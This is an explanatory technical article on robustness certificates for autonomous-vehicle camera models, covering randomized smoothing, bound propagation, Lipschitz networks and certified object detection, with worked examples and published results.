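# Robustness certification for autonomous-driving vision and its limits against smooth and generated attacks

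## What does a robustness certificate for a driving camera claim?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a vision model's output stays the same, or within stated bounds, for every image in a declared set of altered images. Researchers turned to such proofs in the late 2010s because stronger attacks kept breaking defences against manipulated images that had reported good results against earlier attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the proofs as a way out of this cycle.

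A robustness certificate would be useful for an automated vehicle, but how useful depends on which image changes it covers. Most existing proofs cover small changes to individual pixels. Shadows, haze and the changes that a generator can produce are often large when measured pixel by pixel, even where a human driver would hardly notice them, so these proofs may not cover such changes.

An automated vehicle's camera feeds several neural networks, each with a different kind of output. A sign classifier takes a cropped picture of a sign and returns one label from a fixed list. An object detector takes the whole frame and returns boxes, each with a label and a score. A segmentation network labels every pixel as road, lane line, pavement and so on. Some systems skip these steps and compute a steering angle directly from the pixels. Attacks exist on all of these networks. *Adversarial Examples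 in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) reviews attacks on sign recognition, vehicle and person detection, lane segmentation and depth estimation from a single camera. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) sorts physical attacks by form (patches, stickers, projected light, printed images, clothing) and includes one attack on a steering model.

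As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera delivers an image x, and the sign classifier f returns "stop". Somebody then alters the sign so that a person still reads "stop" but the classifier returns a speed limit. Eykholt and colleagues achieved this with a method that Yan and Yin describe, and the change to the image is called an adversarial perturbation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat a human annotator as a second classifier. In their definition, the altered image changes the machine's answer but not the human's, and it stays close to the original in the space of features that the human perceives. Nobody can write down that space, so researchers use a measure on pixels instead, which causes much of the trouble with shadows and haze.

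### The general form

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, write a certificate as a yes-or-no function with one obligation. If it returns "yes" for an image x, then

for all x′ in S(x): f(x′) = f(x).

S(x) is the perturbation set, the declared set of altered versions of x. For a steering model, a bound replaces the equality, for example that f(x′) stays within two degrees of f(x). If the altered stop sign lies in S(x), the guarantee holds whether a vandal or the weather caused the change.

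The set is part of the threat model, which states what an attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge. Work on certificates usually assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the network, including its weights. Zargarbashi and colleagues withhold only the random noise that their method draws anew for each query.

A certification method is sound if its "yes" is never wrong, and complete if its "no" always means that some image in S(x) changes the answer. Most practical methods are sound but incomplete, so if one fails to certify the stop sign, the classifier may be fragile there, or the proof method may just be too coarse. According to *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), most methods are incomplete because complete verification is NP-complete, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the network.

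The car receives only an image of the sign that an attacker may already have altered, so the certificate's set must be centered on that image rather than the clean one. If the set is symmetric and the attacker moved the image by at most r, the clean image lies within r of the received one, and a certificate of radius r around the received image covers it. For asymmetric sets, Zargarbashi and colleagues define an inverse set. If an attacker can only darken pixels, for example, the defender has to check all the ways of brightening the received image.

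### Measuring a change to an image

Most certificates define S(x) by the size of the pixel change δ = x′ − x, usually measured with the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A set that contains every change up to a given norm is called a ball, and that maximum norm is its radius.

Neither norm depends on where in the image the changes are, but two other quantities describe how the changes are arranged. Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences in δ between horizontally and vertically neighbouring pixels. Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles per pixel. A three-by-three grey image with pixel values from 0 to 255 can show how the four quantities differ.

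| Change to the nine pixels | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Total variation | Spatial frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine darker by 10 | 10 | 30 | 0 | Zero |
| Columns darker by 2, 10 and 14, like the edge of a soft shadow | 14 | 30 | 36 | Mostly low |
| Centre pixel darker by 30 | 30 | 30 | 120 | All frequencies equally |
| Checkerboard of +10 and −10 | 10 | 30 | 240 | The highest a pixel grid can hold, half a cycle per pixel |

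All four changes have the same ℓ2 norm. Shuffling the nine entries of any of them leaves both norms unchanged but can change the total variation a great deal. Total variation also ignores a constant shift, as the top row shows. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) ran into this in *Breaking certified defenses* when they wanted natural-looking perturbations, and they added a separate penalty on the average change in each colour channel.

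The toy image is small enough for a complete certificate. Suppose a classifier adds up the nine pixel values and outputs "stop" if the sum exceeds a threshold, which this image's sum does by 93. For a linear rule with weights w and offset b, the ℓ2 distance from an image to the point where the output flips is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. Here every weight is 1, so ‖w‖₂ is 3 and the distance is 31. Any change with an ℓ2 norm below 31 therefore leaves the output at "stop", including all four in the table. The even darkening comes closest to flipping it, lowering the sum by 90 and leaving it 3 above the threshold, while the checkerboard shifts the sum by only 10. Darkening every pixel by 11 instead raises the norm to 33 and lowers the sum by 99, which flips the output. The certificate still holds, because it covers only changes with a norm below 31.

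Papers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which makes the radii look tiny. Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels to one pixel, 25 levels to each of a hundred pixels, or 8 levels to each of a thousand. A 224 by 224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels.

"Smooth" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. A smooth perturbation varies little between neighbouring pixels, like the shadow in the second row of the table. A smoothed classifier is a model that returns whichever label a base network gives most often when random noise is added to the image. Smoothing a classifier gives it no special protection against smooth perturbations.

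### The parts that can fail separately

Suppose the stop-sign classifier has a certificate of ℓ2 radius 0.25. Several things can still be wrong, independently of one another.

The set of image changes that a certificate covers may not include those that occur on the road. If a tree's shadow on a sign changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 5, a certificate with a smaller ℓ2 radius doesn't cover that change.

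A certificate may also guarantee the wrong property. A fixed label is enough for a sign classifier, but a planner may need to know how far away the sign is. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) certifies position instead. Its method takes an image from an event-based camera and the known geometry of a target, such as a stop sign, and bounds the camera's position relative to the target, accounting for uncertainty in the camera parameters and the target geometry. This bound would be more useful to a braking system than a guarantee that the label stays the same.

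Certificates also differ in how certain they are. Some methods give a deterministic proof. Others, including randomized smoothing, estimate probabilities from noisy samples and have a small chance of certifying wrongly; Li and colleagues give 99.9% as a typical confidence level. Deterministic methods have so far had lower certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. At a radius of about 0.14 on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, Zargarbashi and colleagues measure a certified accuracy of 56.1% for randomized smoothing and quote 41.2% for the best deterministic method in their comparison, though on a different architecture.

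Because smoothing needs around 2,000 runs of the network per image, the same authors then propose a weaker guarantee that takes only one run to certify a label (51 in all, counting the runs that choose the label). In exchange, it may approve up to 5% of future inputs whose label an attacker has flipped. That 5% is an average over inputs and doesn't bound the rate for any single image or class. The authors warn that rare classes can exceed it, so the rate for stop signs could be much higher.

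A certificate can also hold for a wrong label, because the general form compares f(x′) with f(x) and never with the truth. If the classifier stably reads the untouched stop sign as a speed limit, it gets a certificate for "speed limit". Such certificates are common. With randomized smoothing on a standard ImageNet network, Zargarbashi and colleagues certify 64.9% of images at radius 0.25, but the certified accuracy, which counts only correct labels, is 53.6%. Roughly one certificate in six is therefore for a wrong label. For their larger model, a vision transformer behind a denoiser, the figures are 79.0% and 55.2%, so about three certificates in ten are for wrong labels. Some of these mistakes are mild, since ImageNet separates many near-identical breeds of dog, but reading a stop sign as a speed limit is serious. On the road, the car can compute whether a certificate holds for the current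 frame, but it has no true label to check the prediction against.

An attacker can create images that receive a wrong label together with a strong, technically correct certificate. Ghiasi and colleagues did this with the Shadow Attack, and they advise caution in reading a certificate as a sign that the label is correct.

Finally, the software may not carry out the mathematics exactly. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes the radius in the theorem from the radius a program computes. Because computers round numbers, the computed radius can be unsound even when the theorem is correct.

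Certified accuracy means little without a radius because it depends heavily on the radius chosen. The ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues reach 49% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Part of the decline comes from the extra noise needed to certify larger radii, which also lowers ordinary accuracy from 67% for the model used at radius 0.5 to 44% for the one used at 3.0.

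### Proofs, tests and approvals

Unlike a certificate, a passed test against known attacks shows only that those attacks failed. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence in order to get around it, have broken many defences that passed ordinary tests. A sound proof covers adaptive attacks within the perturbation set, including ones nobody has invented yet, but adaptive attackers will look for attacks outside the set, where the proof gives no protection.

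A successful attack puts an upper bound on a model's robustness, while a certificate puts a lower bound on it, and the two can be far apart. Li and colleagues compared the best published results as of August 2022 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with every pixel value allowed to change by up to 8 levels out of 255. The best models kept more than 65% accuracy under strong attack, while the best certified accuracy was 40%. These are different models, so the gap reflects both loose proofs and the accuracy lost by training a network that a verifier can handle.

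Tests have a wider reach than certificates. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes injecting 72 camera and lidar perturbations into the live sensor streams of a full-scale vehicle while it drove. Camera perturbations with a low average error in offline tests could still make the driving unstable, which no certificate for a single image would reveal. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests of eight camera and three radar perturbations on five systems that combine the two sensors. Even moderate camera perturbations caused severe performance losses, so adding a second sensor does not by itself make up for a fragile camera.

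*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports that an altered stop sign combined with severe sun glare left the perception system outside its safety margins as the car approached. Small changes in the height of the sun had a large effect. This shows a failure under the tested conditions. If the system had passed, it could still have failed at sun angles between the tested ones, whereas a certificate over a range of angles is meant to cover every angle in that range.

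A robustness certificate is a theorem about one function and one set of inputs. It could serve as evidence in a safety case under the standards for road vehicles, but neither a proof nor a test amounts to regulatory approval. That approval, also called certification, is an authority's legal decision about a complete vehicle, including its brakes, sensors and software.

### Four assumptions about the disturbance

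Nothing so far specifies how to choose S(x). Researchers make four kinds of assumption about it, and Li and colleagues treat the first as the standard case and the others as extensions.

| Assumption | What the declared set limits | Example on the stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| The disturbance is small in norm | The ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size of the pixel change | Every pixel value moves by at most 2 levels |
| It stays inside a region | The area; pixel values inside it are free | A sticker covers 2% of the image |
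| A few physical parameters determine it | The range of each parameter, such as angle, brightness or blur | The camera tilts by up to 3 degrees |
| A learned model produces it | The range of the control values (the latent space) from which the model makes the change | A generator adds fog of varying density |

A proof that assumes one kind of image change rarely helps with another. A sticker may turn white pixels black, which puts the altered image far outside any small norm ball around the original. A tilt of a few degrees has a single parameter, but it moves every edge in the picture, so the pixel change has a large norm.

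The tree's shadow on the stop sign does not easily fit any of the four assumptions. Unless it is very faint, it changes the image too much for the first, and if it falls across the whole sign, it is too wide for the second. It fits the third only if its shape and darkness can be described with a few numbers, and the fourth only if a generator can reproduce shadows like it.

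## How is an image classifier proved stable?

Most certificates assume a disturbance of small norm, and researchers prove nearly all of them in one of three ways. Randomized smoothing takes a vote among the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the image. Bound propagation computes a range that must contain the network's scores under any allowed disturbance. Lipschitz networks are built to limit how fast their scores can change as the image changes. Certificates for bounding boxes, stickers and weather mostly adapt one of these techniques, so they share its weaknesses.

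### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing starts from a base classifier f, which can be any classifier at all, and adds Gaussian noise to every pixel value. In symbols, the smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and σ²I means that every pixel value receives independent noise of the same strength. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. For a picture of a stop sign, their procedure runs as follows:

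1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label, "stop", as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns "stop".
3. From that count, compute a lower bound pA on the true probability of "stop" that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If pA is above one half, return "stop" and a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because a count on the first hundred would favour whichever label happened to win there. The certified radius is

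R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The term pB is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up label. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The procedure above uses the cautious value pB = 1 − pA, which shortens the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). Suppose σ is 0.5 and f returns "stop" for about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies. Then pA is 0.99 and R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

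The proof is short when there are only two labels. An attacker shifts the image x by δ, which moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies to x + δ. The proof assumes only that f returns "stop" on at least 99% of the cloud around x. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, the classifier that fits this fact and loses the most "stop" votes through the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. If the shift is exactly that long, the centre of the cloud lands on the boundary and "stop" gets half the votes. If the shift is shorter, "stop" keeps a majority even for this worst classifier, and therefore also for f.

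The perturbation set is an ℓ2 ball because Gaussian noise of equal strength in every pixel is the same in every direction, so the worst-case effect of a perturbation δ depends only on its length, the ℓ2 norm. Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, that for any δ longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same probabilities for which the vote would flip. A better analysis of the same vote therefore cannot extend the ball in any direction, including that of a soft shadow. Certifying a larger region requires different noise or more knowledge about f.

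The theorem assumes nothing about the architecture of f, so smoothing could certify classifiers on full-size ImageNet photographs when other methods could not. But f must classify noisy images correctly. Networks trained only on clean images tend to fail at this because noisy images look unlike ordinary photographs, so Cohen and colleagues train f on noisy images.

Sampling also limits the certified radius R. If all n copies are classified as "stop", the best lower bound is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, this bound is 0.99993, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5, however stable the classifier is. The limit rises slowly with more samples. Reaching 4σ takes about 220,000 unanimous copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

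Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a single graphics card. Predicting a label without certifying a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies of the image, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, though the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Even inside the certified radius, an attacker may be able to push the vote close to a tie and make the classifier abstain most of the time. If the classifier abstains on a stop sign, the car's software can detect the abstention but must still determine whether to brake.

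Denoised smoothing avoids retraining the classifier by putting a denoiser in front of an ordinary network. In newer versions the denoiser is a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise. The theorem holds for any f, so the denoiser and the network together can count as f. Each noisy copy must then pass through both. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, credit diffusion models with further improving the results of smoothing. But the gain in certified accuracy can be small. Most of the extra certificates that Zargarbashi and colleagues obtained with their denoised vision transformer were for wrong labels.

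### Bound propagation

Bound propagation starts with a range for every pixel value and computes, layer by layer, which values the network can output. Because each pixel has its own range, ℓ∞ is the natural norm for this method.

A network with two neurons is enough to show the method and its main difficulty. Let x be a change in the brightness of the whole sign, anywhere from −3 to 3 levels. Each neuron applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

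h₁ = ReLU(x + 2), h₂ = ReLU(x).

The margin m is the score of "stop" minus the score of the runner-up, which equals h₁ − h₂ + 0.2. If m stays positive over the whole range of x, the label is stable.

With plain intervals, x + 2 lies between −1 and 5, so h₁ lies between 0 and 5. Likewise, h₂ lies between 0 and 3. The lowest margin these intervals allow is 0 − 3 + 0.2 = −2.8, so the proof fails, even though the true minimum is 0.2. The interval calculation combined h₁ = 0, which occurs only when x is −2 or less, with h₂ = 3, which occurs only when x is 3, so no single brightness change can produce both.

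Linear bounds, the idea behind the 2018 method CROWN, reduce this error by keeping track of x. In place of a fixed range, each neuron gets a straight line above it and another below it:

- From −3 to 3, ReLU(x) never rises above the line 0.5(x + 3), so h₂ ≤ 0.5x + 1.5.
- ReLU(x + 2) never falls below x + 2, so h₁ ≥ x + 2.

Together they give m ≥ 0.5x + 0.7, which has a minimum of −0.8 at x = −3. The lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1. With a better choice, h₁ ≥ 0.5(x + 2), the x terms cancel and m ≥ −0.3. The "α" in the name of the verifier α,β-CROWN refers to choosing such slopes by optimization.

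The last step, branch and bound, splits the problem according to whether the first neuron is off or on. If it is off, x is at most −2, both neurons output zero and m = 0.2. If it is on, h₁ equals x + 2 exactly. The second neuron's range also shrinks to −2 to 3, so the line above it drops to 0.6(x + 2). Then m ≥ 0.4(x + 2) + 0.2, which is never below 0.2. Since m is positive in both cases, the label is certified.

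| Method | Lowest margin it can guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −2.8 | No certificate |
| Linear bounds, slope 1 | −0.8 | No certificate |
| Linear bounds, best slope | −0.3 | No certificate |
| Linear bounds after one split | 0.2 | Certificate |

In a deep network, the verifier substitutes the lines that bound each neuron backward through the layers until it has a linear function of the pixels that bounds the margin from below. The minimum of that function over a box is easy to find, because each pixel takes whichever end of its range makes the function smaller. Splitting takes the most computation, because each undecided neuron can double the number of cases and a large network has many of them.

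A yearly competition compares these tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, rank 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN first. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and the rest by finding a counterexample. A deliberately simple baseline that uses only optimized linear bounds produced 544 proofs, though it ran without a graphics card and covered fewer benchmarks.

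The people who submit benchmarks choose networks and radii that suit a competition, so solving 94% of the problems does not mean certifying 94% of images. The two vision transformers in the competition have two and three layers, fewer than 80,000 parameters, and about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Verifiers can also be wrong. The organizers counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. In the long term, they want tools to output proofs, which a second program could then check.

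One of the benchmarks uses three networks that classify German traffic signs into 43 classes. Most of their weights are restricted to +1 and −1 to suit the small computers in vehicles. Two of the networks are more than 95% accurate on German test images, but between 81% and 89% accurate on Belgian and Chinese ones. Each problem lets every pixel value change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels, and the verifier has 480 seconds to solve it. The benchmark has only three test images per network, so it can be used to compare verifiers but not to establish what share of traffic signs a classifier reads stably.

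### Training a network that a verifier can handle

Verifiers do poorly on ordinarily trained networks, so researchers change the training. Yan and Yin identify adversarial training and randomized smoothing as promising defences for automated driving. Adversarial training trains the network on the worst altered image an attack can find. Certified training uses the worst margin the bounds allow, even if no real image reaches it.

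Interval bound propagation (IBP) training computes that margin with plain intervals. The intervals are very loose at first, as in the two-neuron example, but training pushes the weights towards values that make them tight. CROWN-IBP keeps these easily computed intervals for the inner layers and computes linear bounds for the final scores, which makes early training more stable. MTL-IBP mixes the interval loss with the loss on attacked images to preserve more accuracy.

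Training a network so that it can be certified still lowers its accuracy considerably. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained with MTL-IBP and checked with α,β-CROWN. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2 levels per pixel value, the standard network classifies 83.5% of clean images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0%. At 8 levels, these figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. The certified accuracy of 35.5% is below the 40% that Li and colleagues recorded in 2022 as the best result for changes of this size.

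Proving these numbers takes a lot of computing time. Out of 60,000 attempts, 2,994 hit the limit of 1,000 seconds, and these unfinished attempts alone took about 830 hours. Of the two networks trained for 2 levels, the wider one has the lower certified accuracy, 60.3%, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the standard network. If every unfinished case were stable, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The published ranking may therefore reflect which network is easier to verify rather than which is more robust.

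### Lipschitz networks

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change of its input. Suppose this holds, in the ℓ2 norm, for the list of scores that a classifier computes. Changing the image by δ then moves the list by at most L‖δ‖₂. The margin shrinks fastest when the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount, and in that case it shrinks by √2 times the movement of the list. The label therefore holds as long as √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than the margin, which gives

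R = margin / (√2 · L).

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the radius is about 0.35. One run of the network yields both the label and the certificate. The margin can also help flag doubtful inputs, which is a basis for certified detection.

The hard part is finding a small L that provably holds. The product of the layers' constants is always a valid L for a chain of layers, but it can be far larger than the true constant. If one layer stretches its input threefold in one direction and shrinks it threefold in another, and the next layer does the reverse, the two together change nothing. The true constant is therefore 1, but the product is 9. Ten such pairs still change nothing, but their product is about 3.5 billion, so a healthy margin yields a radius of almost zero. Even the exact constant of an ordinary network might be too large to be useful, because a global L has to cover the steepest point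 in the whole input space, including inputs that look nothing like photographs.

Lipschitz networks avoid the problem by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate and reflect but never stretch, so each layer's constant is exactly 1 and so is the product. Until recently, these networks stayed small because such matrices were hard to train. Hu and colleagues update the matrices in steps that keep them almost exactly orthogonal, and correct the accumulated error once per pass through the training data. They also replace convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts that move some channels by one position. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

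The resulting LipNeXt networks have up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, the largest reaches a certified accuracy of 41.2% at ℓ2 radius 36/255 (about 0.14), with 57.0% accuracy on clean images. A separately trained version reaches 22.4% at radius 1, with 41.0% on clean images. Hu and colleagues describe these results as gains of 3 and 8 percentage points over earlier work, but the 8-point gain is over a network of 51 million parameters. At the smaller radius, the earlier BRONet network had already reached 40.7% with the help of generated training images, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet. Size still clearly helps, since widening the network from 64 million to one billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes.

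Smoothing makes a Lipschitz function out of an arbitrary one. If p(x) is the probability that f returns a given label under noise, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever f is. A shift of length r can lower this quantity by at most r/σ for the most likely label and raise it by at most r/σ for the runner-up. The two values cannot meet until r reaches (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), which is the smoothing radius for any number of labels. A box coordinate has no majority label, so smoothing for detectors uses percentiles of the noisy outputs.

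### What each technique costs and certifies

| | Randomized smoothing | Bound propagation with splitting | Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand on the network | Accurate under heavy noise | Moderate size, usually certified training | Special layers that never stretch distances |
| Usual norm | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
| Guarantee | Typically 99.9% confidence per image | Deterministic | Deterministic |
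| Cost per image | Thousands of runs or more; 110 seconds for Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet | From seconds to more than 1,000 seconds | One run |
| Certified accuracy | ImageNet: 56.1% at radius 0.14 for Zargarbashi and colleagues, 37% at 1.0 for Cohen and colleagues | CIFAR-10: 66.0% at 2 levels and 35.5% at 8 levels for Ladner and colleagues | ImageNet: 41.2% at radius 0.14 and 22.4% at 1.0 for Hu and colleagues |

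The middle column is hard to compare with the others because the norms differ. A 64-by-64-pixel colour picture of a sign has 12,288 values. If each value may change by up to 2 levels, the ℓ2 norm of the total change can reach 0.87, and at 3 levels it can reach 1.30. The smoothing certificate of radius 1.16 from the worked example therefore covers every change of up to 2 levels but not every change of up to 3. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, even a unanimous vote would give a radius too small to cover every change of up to 5 levels, the middle setting in the traffic-sign benchmark.

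On ImageNet at radius 1, the 2019 result for smoothing still exceeds LipNeXt's by about 15 points. Hu and colleagues object that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unfit for security-critical uses, which need an absolute guarantee. At 30 certificates a second, a rate of 0.1% would allow about 108 false certificates per hour of driving. But a false certificate here overstates the radius, which matters only if a disturbance falls between the true radius and the stated one. Certificates for wrong labels are far more common, and deterministic methods issue those too.

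Computing time is a more practical objection. No car can spend 110 seconds on a frame, and Hu and colleagues note that smoothing is so slow that most evaluations of it have used 1,000 images or fewer. Branch and bound has the same problem. Engineers can use both techniques in a laboratory to measure how often a classifier is stable before they install it. Only a Lipschitz network can realistically compute a radius for every frame while the car is moving.

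### The same recipe, a different certificate

Certified accuracy is measured in advance and describes one trained network. Training starts from random weights and shuffles the images, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) studied how much certified accuracy depends on the seed.

They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changing only the seed and stopping when test accuracy reached 99.4%. They did the same with NASA images of the Martian surface, classified by whether they show frost, stopping at 84%. Then they ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

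| Images | ℓ∞ radius | Mean certified share | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracies of the ten MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. Networks with nearly identical test accuracy can still differ greatly in certification, and on MNIST the best and worst seeds were about 80 points apart. Le and Cao compare this spread with the largest gains reported in eleven papers on certified robustness, including LipNeXt. Those gains range from 2 to just under 10 points, and none of the papers gives a confidence interval.

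The comparison is a fair warning but too harsh on those papers. Le and Cao used ordinary training, without certified training or Lipschitz layers, and chose radii at which the certified share drops steeply, where small differences between networks have the largest effect. Nobody has shown that networks built for certification vary as much. The Mars results are also weaker evidence than the MNIST results. If each network passed or failed each of 100 images independently, chance would produce a spread of 4 to 5 points, and the measured spread was about 5 or 6 points for most of the Mars radii.

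Le and Cao then split the 100 images into halves to test whether the seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.97 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.31 on the Mars images. Choosing the best of ten seeds is therefore reasonable only if somebody measures the chosen network again on images that were not used to choose it.

A certificate that α,β-CROWN has proved for one network and one image remains valid regardless of the results other training seeds would have given. But carmakers retrain their perception models, and the share of images certified for the old model is poor evidence of the share for the new one, even if both classify signs equally accurately in ordinary tests. Each update needs its own verification, which can take 1,000 seconds or more per image.

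## How are the proofs extended to boxes and pixel labels?

A certificate for a sign classifier covers a single label, but detectors and segmentation networks return many outputs per image, and some of these are positions rather than labels.

The edges of a detector's boxes are continuous coordinates. Almost any change to the image moves them slightly, so a proof can only show that they stay within a range. The number of boxes can change too. A detector first proposes far more boxes than there are objects, then removes the extras in a step called non-maximum suppression. This step drops every box whose score is below a threshold, keeps the highest-scoring box that remains, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats until every box has been kept or deleted. Because of this step, a tiny change to the image can make the output jump. If two overlapping boxes around a stop sign score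 0.801 and 0.800, the change can reverse their order, and the detector then reports the other box.

A segmentation network returns only labels, one for each pixel. Images in Cityscapes, a standard set of street scenes, are 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, so each has about 2.1 million labels. If each label's certificate has a 0.1% chance of being false, one image could contain about 2,100 false certificates. Proving that every label stays the same is also infeasible in practice, because a single unstable pixel on the outline of a car would make the proof fail.

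### Bounding one edge of a box

Randomized smoothing needs a replacement for the majority vote when it is applied to boxes, because the predicted position of an edge is rarely exactly the same across noisy copies of an image. Averaging the positions is possible but gives a weak guarantee. Suppose the left edge of a box can lie anywhere from 0 to 1,000 pixels and its average over the noisy copies is 500. For a perturbation whose ℓ2 norm equals the noise level σ, the theorem for averages guarantees only that the new average lies between 159 and 841. The guarantee would be the same even if every predicted position were within two pixels of 500, because the theorem uses only the average and the minimum and maximum possible positions, not the spread of the predictions.

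Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, take the median instead. Let Φ be the inverse of the Φ⁻¹ in the classifier's radius, so that Φ(1) is about 0.84. If an attacker shifts the image by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε, the new median lies between two percentiles of the values around the unshifted image:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).

When ε = σ, the bounds are the 16th and 84th percentiles. Suppose the detector runs on many noisy copies of a frame with a stop sign, and the left edge of the box has a 16th percentile at pixel 409, a median at 412 and an 84th percentile at 416. The smoothed detector reports 412, and no perturbation of norm σ or less can move the reported edge below 409 or above 416.

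The proof turns the edge's position into a yes-or-no question, whether the edge lies at or below pixel 416, so that the theorem for classifiers applies. The edge lies at or below 416 in 84% of the noisy copies, which is one standard deviation above an even split. A shift of length σ can lower this by at most one standard deviation, so the edge is still at or below 416 in at least half the copies, and so is the median. The same argument with pixel 409 gives the lower limit.

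This range depends on how closely the noisy copies agree, and a few outliers hardly affect it. The median is also always a position that the detector returned for some copy. If half the copies put a box around one car and half around its neighbour, an average would place the box between the two.

### From edges to a certified detection

Chiang and colleagues describe a box by five coordinates, its four edges and its label. They certify the label only if its upper and lower limits are the same. They judge the position by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A detection is certifiably correct if its IoU with the true box stays above 0.5 for every position the edges can take. The box with the lowest IoU always has each edge at one end of its range, so checking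 2⁴ = 16 boxes is enough.

If the detector has perfectly located a sign 100 pixels wide and high, and each edge can move by 10 pixels either way, the worst of the 16 boxes is the smallest, 80 by 80, with an IoU of 0.64. If each edge can move by 15 pixels, the smallest box is 70 by 70, the IoU is 0.49 and the certificate fails. Each edge can therefore move inward by just under 15% of the box's width, which is only about four pixels for a distant sign 30 pixels wide.

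The theorem holds for any function from images to numbers, so it covers the whole detector, including non-maximum suppression, without a separate analysis. But the function must return a list of fixed length and order, and the number and order of a detector's boxes vary. If the detector finds an extra dog in one noisy copy and lists it first, every later entry moves down a place, and the medians mix coordinates of different objects. Chiang and colleagues therefore sort the boxes by position and put them into separate bins by label and by location in a three-by-three grid, so that a dog found in only some copies doesn't shift the entries for cars. They also put a denoiser in front of the detector and do not retrain the detector itself.

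They tested this on 5,000 images from COCO, a set of everyday photographs, with σ = 0.25 and 2,000 noisy copies per image. The certified radius ε was 0.36, equivalent to changing one pixel value by 92 levels out of 255. For that ratio of ε to σ, the formula gives roughly the 7th and 93rd percentiles, and the allowance for sampling error widens them to about the 5th and 95th. The results are in average precision, which combines the share of a detector's boxes that are right with the share of real objects it finds.

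| Detector | Ordinary | Smoothed, no attack | Certified at radius 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7% | 31.9% | 4.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
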